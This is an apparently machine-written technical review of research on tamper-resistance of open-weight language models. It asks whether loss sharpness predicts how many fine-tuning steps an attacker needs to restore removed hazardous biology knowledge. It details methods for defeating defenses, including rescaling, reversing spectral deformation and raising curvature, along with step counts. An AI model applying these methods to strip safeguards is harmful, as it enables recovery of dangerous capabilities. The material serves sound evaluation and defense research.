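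For a rotation, $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$ is the identity matrix, so rotated copies train identically under plain gradient descent. Two copies can therefore have the same adaptive sharpness but break at different speeds, or have different adaptive sharpness but break at the same speed. Ordinary sharpness does better because the Hessian of the rescaled copy has the same eigenvalues as the update metric times the original Hessian, so it describes the curvature an attacker would meet when training that copy. But the measurement holds only for that copy, and anyone with the weights can switch to another.

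Tuning the learning rate removes the difference between the first two rows. At a rate of 0.25, the $(1, 1)$ copy breaks in one step. This works because the example has only one output to change. When an attack has to change many outputs, a reparametrization can speed up some and slow down others, and no single learning rate corrects for that.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that if a number is the same for every copy of a model, any minimum attack time computed from it must hold for the copy that breaks fastest. In the table, that copy breaks in one step, so an adaptive sharpness of 2 can guarantee no more than one step at that learning rate. Forecasting doesn't require a guarantee, so adaptive sharpness might still rank models correctly if developers release weights in whatever form training left them and attackers don't change that form.

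### Raising curvature as a defense

Rosati and colleagues turned reparametrization into a defense called spectral deformation. It enlarges the biggest singular values of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. They prove a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value that rises with the singular values of the weight matrices, although the bound is lower where neighbouring matrices are poorly aligned. Scores on general tests changed by at most a point, even with the strongest version they checked.

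The defense aims for the outcome in the last row of the table above. If the curvature is high enough, every learning rate large enough to make progress also makes training diverge, which ruins the attacker's model. The team counts this as a success for the defense, as in their tests of unlearned models. In several tests, however, moderate increases in curvature helped the attacker. The table gives the number of steps needed to make more than 60% of replies harmful, at the lowest learning rate in each test.

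| Model | Steps without the defense | Moderate increase in curvature | Largest increase tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 293 | 33, with at least one run collapsing | All runs collapsed |
| Llama with RepNoise | More than 2,597 | 40 | All runs collapsed |
| OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model | 580 | 16, with at least one run collapsing | All runs collapsed |

RepNoise, an earlier defense from some of the same researchers, kept harmful replies below 10% for the entire attack when used alone. Combined with a moderate version of the second defense, it failed within 40 steps, and none of the runs collapsed. In a separate test, the researchers retrained an image generator whose makers had removed nudity from its output. Some weakly protected versions recovered more nudity than the unprotected version did, though results varied widely between runs.

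Rosati and colleagues expected the speed-up and attribute it to the larger gradients that come with higher curvature. That explanation suits plain gradient descent better than AdamW, which they used in most of these tests, because the size of AdamW's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The two-weight model suggests another reason. If AdamW moves every weight by 0.01 per step, the $(1, 1)$ copy breaks after 23 steps and the $(10, 0.1)$ copy after 5. The steps are equally long, but a small change in $b$ has ten times as much effect when $a$ is 10 as when $a$ is 1.

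These results show that greater sharpness does not consistently make a model more or less durable. With the function and the learning rate held fixed, raising curvature first shortened the attack and then stopped it. The safety loss and the harmful loss both became sharper because a reparametrization changes the Hessian of every loss by the same rule.

Spectral deformation also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, a customer could not adapt the model to legal documents. A later paper, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, 2026), addresses curvature control for particular kinds of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues group it with work that changes a model's curvature while preserving its function and that guarantees convergence results under specified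 assumptions about the attack. Such a guarantee does not cover an attacker who reparametrizes the model first, unless the assumptions allow for it.

### The cost of undoing it

An attacker who knows about the defense can reverse it by making the model larger. Suppose the largest singular value in any of the model's $n$ layers is $M$. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\text{at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ extra layers reduce it to } M^{1/k}$$

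without changing the outputs. With $M$ at one million, five extra layers for each original one bring the largest singular value down to 10. If the defender squares $M$ to a trillion, the attacker needs eleven. The defender's curvature can therefore grow enormously while the attacker's cost grows slowly, and for a given $M$ that cost is proportional to the size of the model.

A companion theorem shows that if a network's inputs are bounded and the parts between its weight matrices respond smoothly, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The same reversal can therefore undo any defense that depends on unlimited curvature. Rosati and colleagues add that defenses which flatten the loss are even easier to undo.

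They measured the resources needed to reverse the defense on a language model with 360 million weights and every layer protected. Reversal required a model roughly four to ten times larger than the protected one, depending on the strength of the defense. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. In a second test, an eight-billion-weight Llama model with one protected layer relearned the hazardous material in 30 to 130 steps after successful reversals, compared with 30 to 80 steps for the unprotected version.

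This overhead would slow an attacker working on a single consumer graphics card, particularly with a larger model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that curvature can help prevent accidental damage and deter people with few resources, but gives no security against a well-funded group.

### Defended models with raised curvature

Rosati and colleagues also used a small curvature increase as an attack on models that other teams had defended. The table gives the number of relearning steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-bio, with standard deviations where the runs differed.

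| Model | Steps as released | Steps after raising curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no unlearning | 100 | 20 |
| RMU | more than 510 | 23 ± 5 |
| RepNoise | more than 510 | 26 ± 5 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | more than 510 | 56 ± 25 |
| NPO with SAM | more than 510 | 70 ± 43 |
| TAR | more than 510 | 70 ± 45, with at least one run collapsing |
| NPO | more than 510 | 73 ± 15 |
| GradDiff | more than 510 | 196 ± 120 |

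Increasing the curvature removed the benefit of flatness training with SAM, although it did not change the models' outputs. As released, NPO with SAM finished the 510 steps at 41% and plain NPO at 55%. After the increase in curvature, they took 70 and 73 steps, respectively, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs.

The team takes these results as support for its view that existing defenses work by flattening the harmful loss in the directions an attack needs. But the undefended model also broke five times faster, which cannot be due to any defense. The increase in curvature may simply have acted like a larger learning rate. In the earlier tests, a higher learning rate broke NPO, NPO with SAM, RMU and TAR at least as fast as raised curvature did. GradDiff fits this explanation less well, since it took 196 steps to break with raised curvature and only 50 at the highest learning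 rate, though its runs varied a lot.

Rosati and colleagues do not report Hessian eigenvalues for these models before and after the change. Their theorem and the size of the change imply that the loss became sharper, but without measured eigenvalues the table can't show how many steps a given rise in sharpness removes.

### A scrubbed classifier

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues asked the related question of whether removing information from a model guarantees that an attacker will need many steps to restore it. In one experiment, they trained a very small version of BERT, an older language model suited to classification, to sort news articles. They then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news, which reduced its accuracy on that pair to about 53%, close to guessing.

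The scrubbed model took 280 steps to recover, while a reparametrized copy with identical outputs and internal representations took 25. A BERT model that had never trained on the news task needed 75 steps, so the scrub gave the reparametrized copy no protection. This comparison uses one run of each copy. Across three runs, the scrubbed model without reparametrization averaged 252 steps, with a standard deviation of 67.

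Each count is the best result from a short list of learning rates, and the highest rate on the list was best for both copies. A higher rate might have reduced the count of 280, so the list's upper limit could explain part of the elevenfold gap.

The researchers also measured something close to average-case sharpness by summing the squared gradients of the model's output over 32 test articles. For a squared-error loss at its minimum, this sum equals the trace of the Hessian.

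| Version | Sum of squared gradients | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11,100 | more than 1,000 |
| Scrubbed | 47,000 | 280 |
| Scrubbed and reparametrized | 101,000 | 25 |
| Before scrubbing | 959,000 | 0 |

Larger sums went with faster recovery, as someone who trusts flatness would predict. Two of the four rows are weak evidence, though, because the first model had learned nothing and the last had nothing to relearn. Between the other two, the sum roughly doubled while the number of steps fell by a factor of eleven, so the sum predicted the direction of the change but was a poor guide to its size.

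Other small tests gave similar results. Copies of a 14-million-weight Pythia model with identical outputs took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn the same set of random associations. In the frozen 160-million-weight Pythia model, scaling down the features that fed the trainable matrix by a factor of 50 raised the median recovery time from 1 step to 306, without changing the model's outputs at release.

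### Filtered and unfiltered models

The largest test concerns a defense unrelated to flatness. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with 6.9 billion weights, one on ordinary data and one on data with hazardous biology filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* (2026) presents this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into a model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned both models on WMDP-bio questions, first as released and then after a rescaling that preserves the outputs. The step counts in the table are medians over three runs.

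| Model | Steps to 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model the other way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its training data still contained everything the filter would have removed. The rescaling required no training or data.

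From this, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once parametrization is taken into account. Their results don't support that conclusion, because they sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one but report no attempt to speed up the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a robust comparison would use the fastest-learning copy of each model. If the unfiltered model also learns faster when rescaled, the filter's advantage could reappear.

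The measurements are also coarse. The researchers checked accuracy every 25 steps, so 125 and 150 steps are only one check apart. They used 100 new questions, so the filtered model's final 45.3% and the slowed model's 42.7% differ by fewer than three questions. On those questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. The slowdown from 125 to 225 steps is much clearer, because all three slowed runs took at least 225 steps and none of the original runs took more than 125.

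That slowdown is a problem for steps-to-break as well as for sharpness. A developer could rescale an ordinary model before release and report nearly twice as many steps, if the tester used a fixed learning rate. An outside evaluator who accepted that count would rank the model above one with filtered training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting recovery times also state the parametrization, the trainable weights, the optimizer and the tuning budget.

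### How far others have checked this

All three 2026 papers on function-preserving curvature changes come from one research group, and Domenic Rosati, Hong Huang, Subhabrata Majumdar, Frank Rudzicz and Hassan Sajjad co-wrote each of them. They reported that their own earlier defense, RepNoise, failed along with the others, so bias towards their own methods is less of a worry. But the BERT result comes from only one pair of runs, and the filtering result from three runs per model. Other teams, including the one that trained the two 6.9-billion-weight models, could repeat the experiments on them, because both models are public and the experiments ran on a single processor. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say they will release their code and data on publication.

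Outside support so far is for the theory. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the limit on curvature-based defenses is consistent with their own analysis, but they comment on the result without replicating it. They study the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. Earlier defenses tried to raise this ratio for the harmful loss, because standard bounds guarantee only slow convergence when it is large. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack can converge faster than the bound guarantees. As in the earlier example of slow directions, a large ratio delays an attack only if the attack must move along a flat direction.

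Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defense also needs a plateau, a region around the released weights where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. Their proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found suggest that this is not true of large language models. Reparametrization can also change the size of the gradient without changing what the model computes. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the harmful loss has length 1.4 at $(1, 1)$ and 10 at $(10, 0.1)$, so a defense that relies on small gradients needs testing on rescaled copies as well.

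## How a predictive claim is tested, and rival predictors

After measuring the sharpness and attack time of many defended models, a researcher still has to determine whether sharpness predicts attack time. Researchers have spent years on the similar question of whether the sharpness of a network's training loss predicts how well the network performs on new data. Early results suggested that it does, but later ones mostly did not.

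### The precedent in generalization

A network's generalization gap is its error rate on new examples minus its error rate on its training examples. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 image classifiers, covering every combination of three values for seven settings such as batch size, depth and learning rate. With repeats and a second dataset, the total exceeded 10,000. They stopped each network at the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted the gap. They then compared about 40 measures with the gap, using Kendall's rank correlation:

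$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two networks form an agreeing pair if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and $\tau$ runs from −1 to 1.

A high $\tau$ can mislead. On Jiang and colleagues' networks, a measure that identifies a network's depth and otherwise guesses at random scored 0.362. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11. Sharpness measures did best overall. Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight, had a plain $\tau$ of 0.484 and a within-group average of 0.516. The distance between a network's trained and initial weights had a correlation of −0.263 with the generalization gap, although some theories predict that networks generalize better when they stay close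 to their initial weights.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a measure that does well on average can still fail every time the depth changes. They argued that a theory should be judged by its worst case. They trained 10,000 networks and counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink. Every measure, including those based on sharpness, was wrong every time for at least one change of settings.

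They also discarded comparisons in which the two gaps differed by less than the noise in the test. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths remained. In a second test, they fitted one straight line per measure to predict the size of the gap across all settings. Sharpness did better in this test. Several measures based on flatness were among the best, and they beat a baseline that ignored the measures.

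*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* repeated the exercise with adaptive sharpness and newer networks.

| Networks | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative, so some of the flattest models had the largest errors |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model | No help in finding the best model, and flatter models did worse on unusual images |
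| 50 versions of BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Correlation of at most 0.04, although errors on one test ranged from 45% to 95% |
| 200 ResNet image classifiers | Strong among networks with the same training recipe, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
| 200 small vision transformers | No strong positive relation, even within one recipe |

In the two sets of small classifiers, higher learning rates gave flatter networks. A high learning rate improves some networks and harms others, so ranking networks by sharpness could give the correct order in one setting and the reverse order in another. An unlearning method's learning rate could affect the sharpness of its forget loss in the same way.

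In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) describe a further problem they call fragility, in which small changes in training can change a measure enormously while barely affecting the network's performance. They trained an image classifier on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a measure built from the sizes of its weights. The path norm started at about 100,000 with one optimizer and was near 0.1 with another, while the test error hardly changed. A measure based on tolerance to random weight noise was steadier, but it gave almost the same values on three datasets of very different difficulty.

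Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to audit it for such failures. For safety losses, an audit would involve training one defense with slightly different optimizers and learning rates, then checking whether sharpness differs greatly among versions that take equally long to break. No such audit appears to have been published.

### Rank correlation with ten defenses

Attack studies have far fewer models than these studies of generalization. A common statistic for a small set is Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings:

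$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Rosati and colleagues attacked ten defenses in the same way, enough for a worked example. They did not measure sharpness, so the table uses each defense's starting score on WMDP-bio as the predictor. Each step count is the lowest average among their five learning rates, since an attacker would choose the fastest. RR redirects a model's internal activations on harmful text. The last row is the model trained on filtered data.

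| Defense | Starting score | Rank | Fastest break (steps) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 2 | 50 | 8 |
| RR | 25.1% | 3 | 23 | 2.5 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 4 | 23 | 2.5 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 5 | 43 | 7 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 7 | 66 | 9 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 8 | 30 | 4.5 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 9 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | 10 | 126 | 10 |

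The squared rank differences add up to 79, so $\rho_s = 1 - 474/990 = 0.52$. With ten defenses, two unrelated rankings would give a coefficient beyond 0.65 in either direction about one time in twenty, so 0.52 is not significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. Dropping the filtered model lowers the coefficient to 0.34.

A study of ten models can easily miss a real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, such a study would find a significant result only about three times in ten. Finding one eight times in ten would take about 30 models. With four models, as in the VISAGE ranking, even a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24.

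Testing many measures raises the chance of a false positive. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* benchmarked 12 definitions of sharpness. If 12 independent measures, none of them related to resistance, were each tested at the 5% level, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant. Researchers need to name their main measure before they see the step counts.

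### Starting score, defense family and distance

The starting score is a confounder if it is related to both sharpness and attack time. In the table, models with higher starting scores tended to last longer, mostly because the filtered model starts highest and lasts longest. Partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity. For sharpness $s$, steps $T$ and starting score $a$,

$$\rho_{sT\cdot a} = \frac{\rho_{sT} - \rho_{sa}\,\rho_{Ta}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sa}^2)(1-\rho_{Ta}^2)}}$$

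Suppose sharpness had a correlation of −0.70 with steps, which would be significant for ten models, and −0.80 with starting score. If the correlation between starting score and steps is 0.52, the partial correlation between sharpness and steps, holding starting score fixed, is −0.55. The significance threshold also rises, because each quantity held fixed reduces the effective sample by one model. The threshold is about 0.70 with one control and about 0.79 with three.

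Differences between defense families can make sharpness correlate with attack time even if sharpness has no effect. RMU, RR and RepNoise act on a model's internal activations, and the fastest attack on each took 23 to 30 steps. GradDiff, NPO, NPO with SAM and SimNPO act on its outputs, and the fastest attack on each took 30 to 50. In 11 of the 12 possible pairings between the two groups, the method that acts on outputs lasted longer, and the twelfth is a tie. Any measure that separated the two groups would therefore look like a good predictor of attack time.

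Pooling families can also hide a real effect. For example, one family might have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and step counts of 50, 40 and 30, while another has sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and step counts of 90, 80 and 70. Within each family, flatter models always last longer. Across all six models, however, Kendall's $\tau$ is +0.2, which suggests that sharper models last slightly longer. The ResNet classifiers showed a similar difference between the trends in subgroups and in the whole set, and the controlled version of $\tau$ that Jiang and colleagues used is designed to detect such differences.

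Distance from the original weights is harder to separate from sharpness. Longer unlearning moves the weights further, and under NPO it also flattens the forget loss. If the extra training slows relearning, sharpness, distance and attack time all change together. Comparing versions of a defense that stopped at the same distance would help, although they may differ in how much they forgot.

### Runs that never break

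At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine unlearned models did not break within the budget. Their step counts are right-censored, meaning that only a lower limit is known. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, 21 contain two unbroken models, so their order is unknown. A concordance index handles this by counting agreement only among pairs whose order is known.

Unbroken models can also be ranked by their final scores. At the lowest learning rate, this ranking, with ELM and RR placed first because they broke, has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the order at the highest rate. The final score was evidently informative about durability for these models. It would be misleading for a defense that keeps the score low for thousands of steps and then fails suddenly, so longer runs are better where the budget allows.

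Even among runs that break, small differences are unreliable because scores are checked only every ten steps. At the highest learning rate, eight of the 36 pairs of unlearned models differ by less than that. The filter that Dziugaite and colleagues applied to noisy comparisons would remove pairs like these. Runs in which the attack wrecks the model need a separate category, since recording them as very long or very short attacks would distort the ranking.

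### Distance and mode connectivity

Some proposed predictors compare the defended model with the original model. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues propose that resistance to relearning depends on where the unlearned weights lie relative to the originals, which they measure by straight-line distance and linear mode connectivity. They also build a defense that controls this relationship. Cheng and Amiri (2025) also apply mode connectivity to unlearning.

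Linear mode connectivity concerns the loss on the straight line between two models. With original weights $\theta_o$ and defended weights $\theta_d$, the barrier between them is

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[\ell\big((1-t)\theta_o + t\theta_d\big) - (1-t)\,\ell(\theta_o) - t\,\ell(\theta_d)\Big]$$

If $B$ is near zero, the models are linearly connected, and an attacker may be able to return to the original model by a short path. A high barrier suggests that the defense moved the model to a separate region, so the attacker would have to cross the barrier or go around it. A high barrier rules out only the straight path, and a curved path with low loss may still exist.

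Rosati and colleagues and *Distance Is Not Enough* both question whether distance alone makes a model resistant. Measuring distance or connectivity requires no knowledge of the attack, but it does require the original weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

Rescaling the weights can increase both the distance and the barrier without changing what the model computes. In the two-weight model from the previous section, whose output is the product of its weights, the copies $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ have the same output. If $(1, 1)$ is the original, the distance to the other copy is 9.0. Halfway along the line between them, the output is about 3.0 instead of 1, so the barrier is 2.05. The second copy breaks much sooner than the original under plain gradient descent, even though both measures make it look safer.

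### Gradient norm and kernel alignment

Other predictors are computed from the harmful loss. One is the initial gradient norm, the length of that loss's gradient at the released weights, which takes one gradient pass to compute. Plain gradient descent should initially reduce the loss faster when the gradient is longer. In the two-weight model, the norm ranks the copies correctly, since the faster copy has the longer gradient.

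Starting gradient size was a worse predictor on real models. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the defended models often started with larger gradients than the undefended one and still lasted longer. Gradient size also matters little when the attacker uses AdamW.

The gradient norm, a rival predictor, can be nearly the same measure as sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that away from a minimum, and for a small radius, worst-case adaptive sharpness is the radius times the norm of the gradient after each entry is multiplied by the size of its weight. A forget loss is usually not at its minimum, so a study that reports the loss's sharpness at a small radius may be reporting a gradient norm.

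A newer candidate is the alignment of the tangent kernel with the loss gradient, from the October 2026 paper by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues. Let $z$ be the model's outputs on the attack data, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The tangent kernel is $K = JJ^\top$. It describes how far the outputs move when a training step pushes on them. If $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the outputs, the alignment is

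$$\kappa = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta h\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The second form follows from the chain rule and lets us compute $\kappa$ with one backward pass, without building the kernel. Alignment is therefore the squared gradient norm per unit of output error. When models give the harmful text almost no probability, $\|g\|$ differs between them by at most a factor of about 1.4 for each word, so kernel alignment and gradient norm rank them similarly.

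Rosati, Carbo and colleagues turn alignment into a bound on attack time. Suppose the alignment never falls below $\kappa$ during the attack, and that $\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$ is always at least $c$ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest value. Gradient descent at a small enough learning rate $\eta$ then needs at most

$$T \le \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\eta c\kappa)} \right\rceil$$

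steps to reduce that excess from $\Delta$ to $\delta$. For the two-weight model $c = 1$, and $\kappa$ is 2 for the slow copy and 100 for the fast one. At a learning rate of 0.001, cutting the loss from 0.5 to 0.125 takes at most 693 steps for the first and 14 for the second. The true counts are 275 and 7, so the bound is loose by a factor of two or so but gets the comparison right.

The bound is an upper limit on attack time, so it can show that a model is weak but not that it is strong. When $\kappa$ is tiny, the limit is huge, but the attack may still finish quickly. The bound also requires the alignment to hold along the whole training path. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say that a kernel statistic measured at release is not enough when the model's internal features change during training, as they do in full fine-tuning.

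One of their examples shows why alignment might still be informative. A model with output $abX$, where $X$ is the input, outputs zero for every input at both $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so its outputs contain no information about the forgotten task in either case. One gradient step of size 1 from $(0, 1)$ restores the task completely, but at $(0, 0)$ the kernel is zero and gradient descent never moves. The removal loss is also flat at $(0, 0)$ and curved at $(0, 1)$, so sharpness distinguishes the two versions just as well. An attacker could escape from $(0, 0)$ by adding a little noise to the weights, since the harmful loss curves downwards in one direction there.

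The condition number of the weights themselves is another possible predictor. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) starts from the observation that this number is typically high in an untrained network and falls during training. Its method repeatedly mixes the current weights with random initial ones to raise the condition number and delay relearning. This mixing also increases the model's distance from the original, so a test of the method would have to separate the effect of the condition number from the effect of distance.

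### Which predictors survive rescaling

| Predictor | Knowledge of the attack | Other requirements | Does rescaling change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness of the safety loss | None | Safety data | Yes |
| Adaptive sharpness of the safety loss | None | Safety data | No, if each weight is simply scaled |
| Distance from the original weights | None | Original weights | Yes |
| Linear mode connectivity | None | Original weights and data for the loss | Yes |
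| Initial gradient norm | Harmful data | None | Yes |
| Kernel alignment | Harmful data | None | Yes |
| Condition number of each weight matrix | None | None | No, if the whole matrix is scaled |

Whether a predictor should change under rescaling depends on the attacker. If the attacker trains the released copy with a fixed recipe, rescaling changes the attack time, and a predictor that stays the same cannot reflect that change. In the two-weight model, the adaptive gradient norm is 1.4 for both copies, although one breaks 39 times as fast. If the attacker can rescale the model first and pick the fastest copy, all copies have the same attack time, and a predictor that differs between them partly measures something irrelevant. A study therefore has to define the attacker before it chooses a measure.

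Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use this stricter definition of attack time: the time the fastest attack in a family takes to succeed. The family may include attacks with different optimizers and rescaling beforehand. They count any preparation work separately from the training steps.

### A study that could test sharpness fairly

A fair test would start from one base model, because a different architecture has a different loss surface. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compares only networks with the same architecture and data for the same reason. Thirty unlearned versions of the base model would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. These could come from six methods with five versions each, if the five versions differed in a single setting such as SAM's radius, with zero as one of the values. The developers would tune all 30 to a similar starting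 score and record each one's distance from the original weights.

Sharpness would have to be measured on the same loss for every model, since each method's forget loss has a different scale. The main measure could be worst-case adaptive sharpness, reported with the gradient norm, at a radius comparable to the distance an attack moves the weights. Adaptive sharpness still shrinks when a model becomes more confident, even if its answers stay the same. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* corrects for this by dividing the model's output scores by their spread, and a refusal loss would need the same correction. Each rival predictor would go through the same analysis, as would the starting score, because sharpness is useful only if it predicts resistance better than the starting score, which an auditor already has.

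The attacks would cover five learning rates and two optimizers, with three random seeds for each combination. A model's attack time would be the shortest of the ten settings' median times across seeds. Checking the score every two steps instead of every ten would break many of the ties in the earlier data. Each model would be tested in three versions with identical outputs, one as trained and two with the attention weights rescaled in opposite directions. The experiment would take 2,700 runs, about a third of the 7,560 in TamperBench.

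Repeating the attacks with new seeds would show how well any predictor could do at best. Jiang and colleagues set a similar ceiling by ranking networks on their true generalization gap plus noise. The ceiling seems fairly high here, since the nine unlearned models' step counts at a learning rate of 0.000005 have a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with those at 0.00003.

With 30 models, the overall correlation would have to exceed about 0.36 to be significant. If the overall correlation were strong but there were none within each of the six families, sharpness would only indicate which method was used. The intervention claim would be supported if raising SAM's radius reduced sharpness and made attacks take longer in every family, provided that forgetting was equally effective across versions.

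Failure on that test would be harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues warn that training directly for a measure can fail to help because the ordinary optimizer already controls it, and plain NPO may already flatten its own forget loss. The study would therefore need to confirm that the extra training changed the measured sharpness.

The copies would show whether a developer could improve a score by rescaling. Each of the 30 models would count once in the main analysis, because three copies of one model are not independent data points. The researchers would then fit a line relating sharpness to attack steps on this base model and use it to predict attack steps on a second one. An auditor who wants to skip the attack needs that prediction to hold for a model that nobody has attacked.
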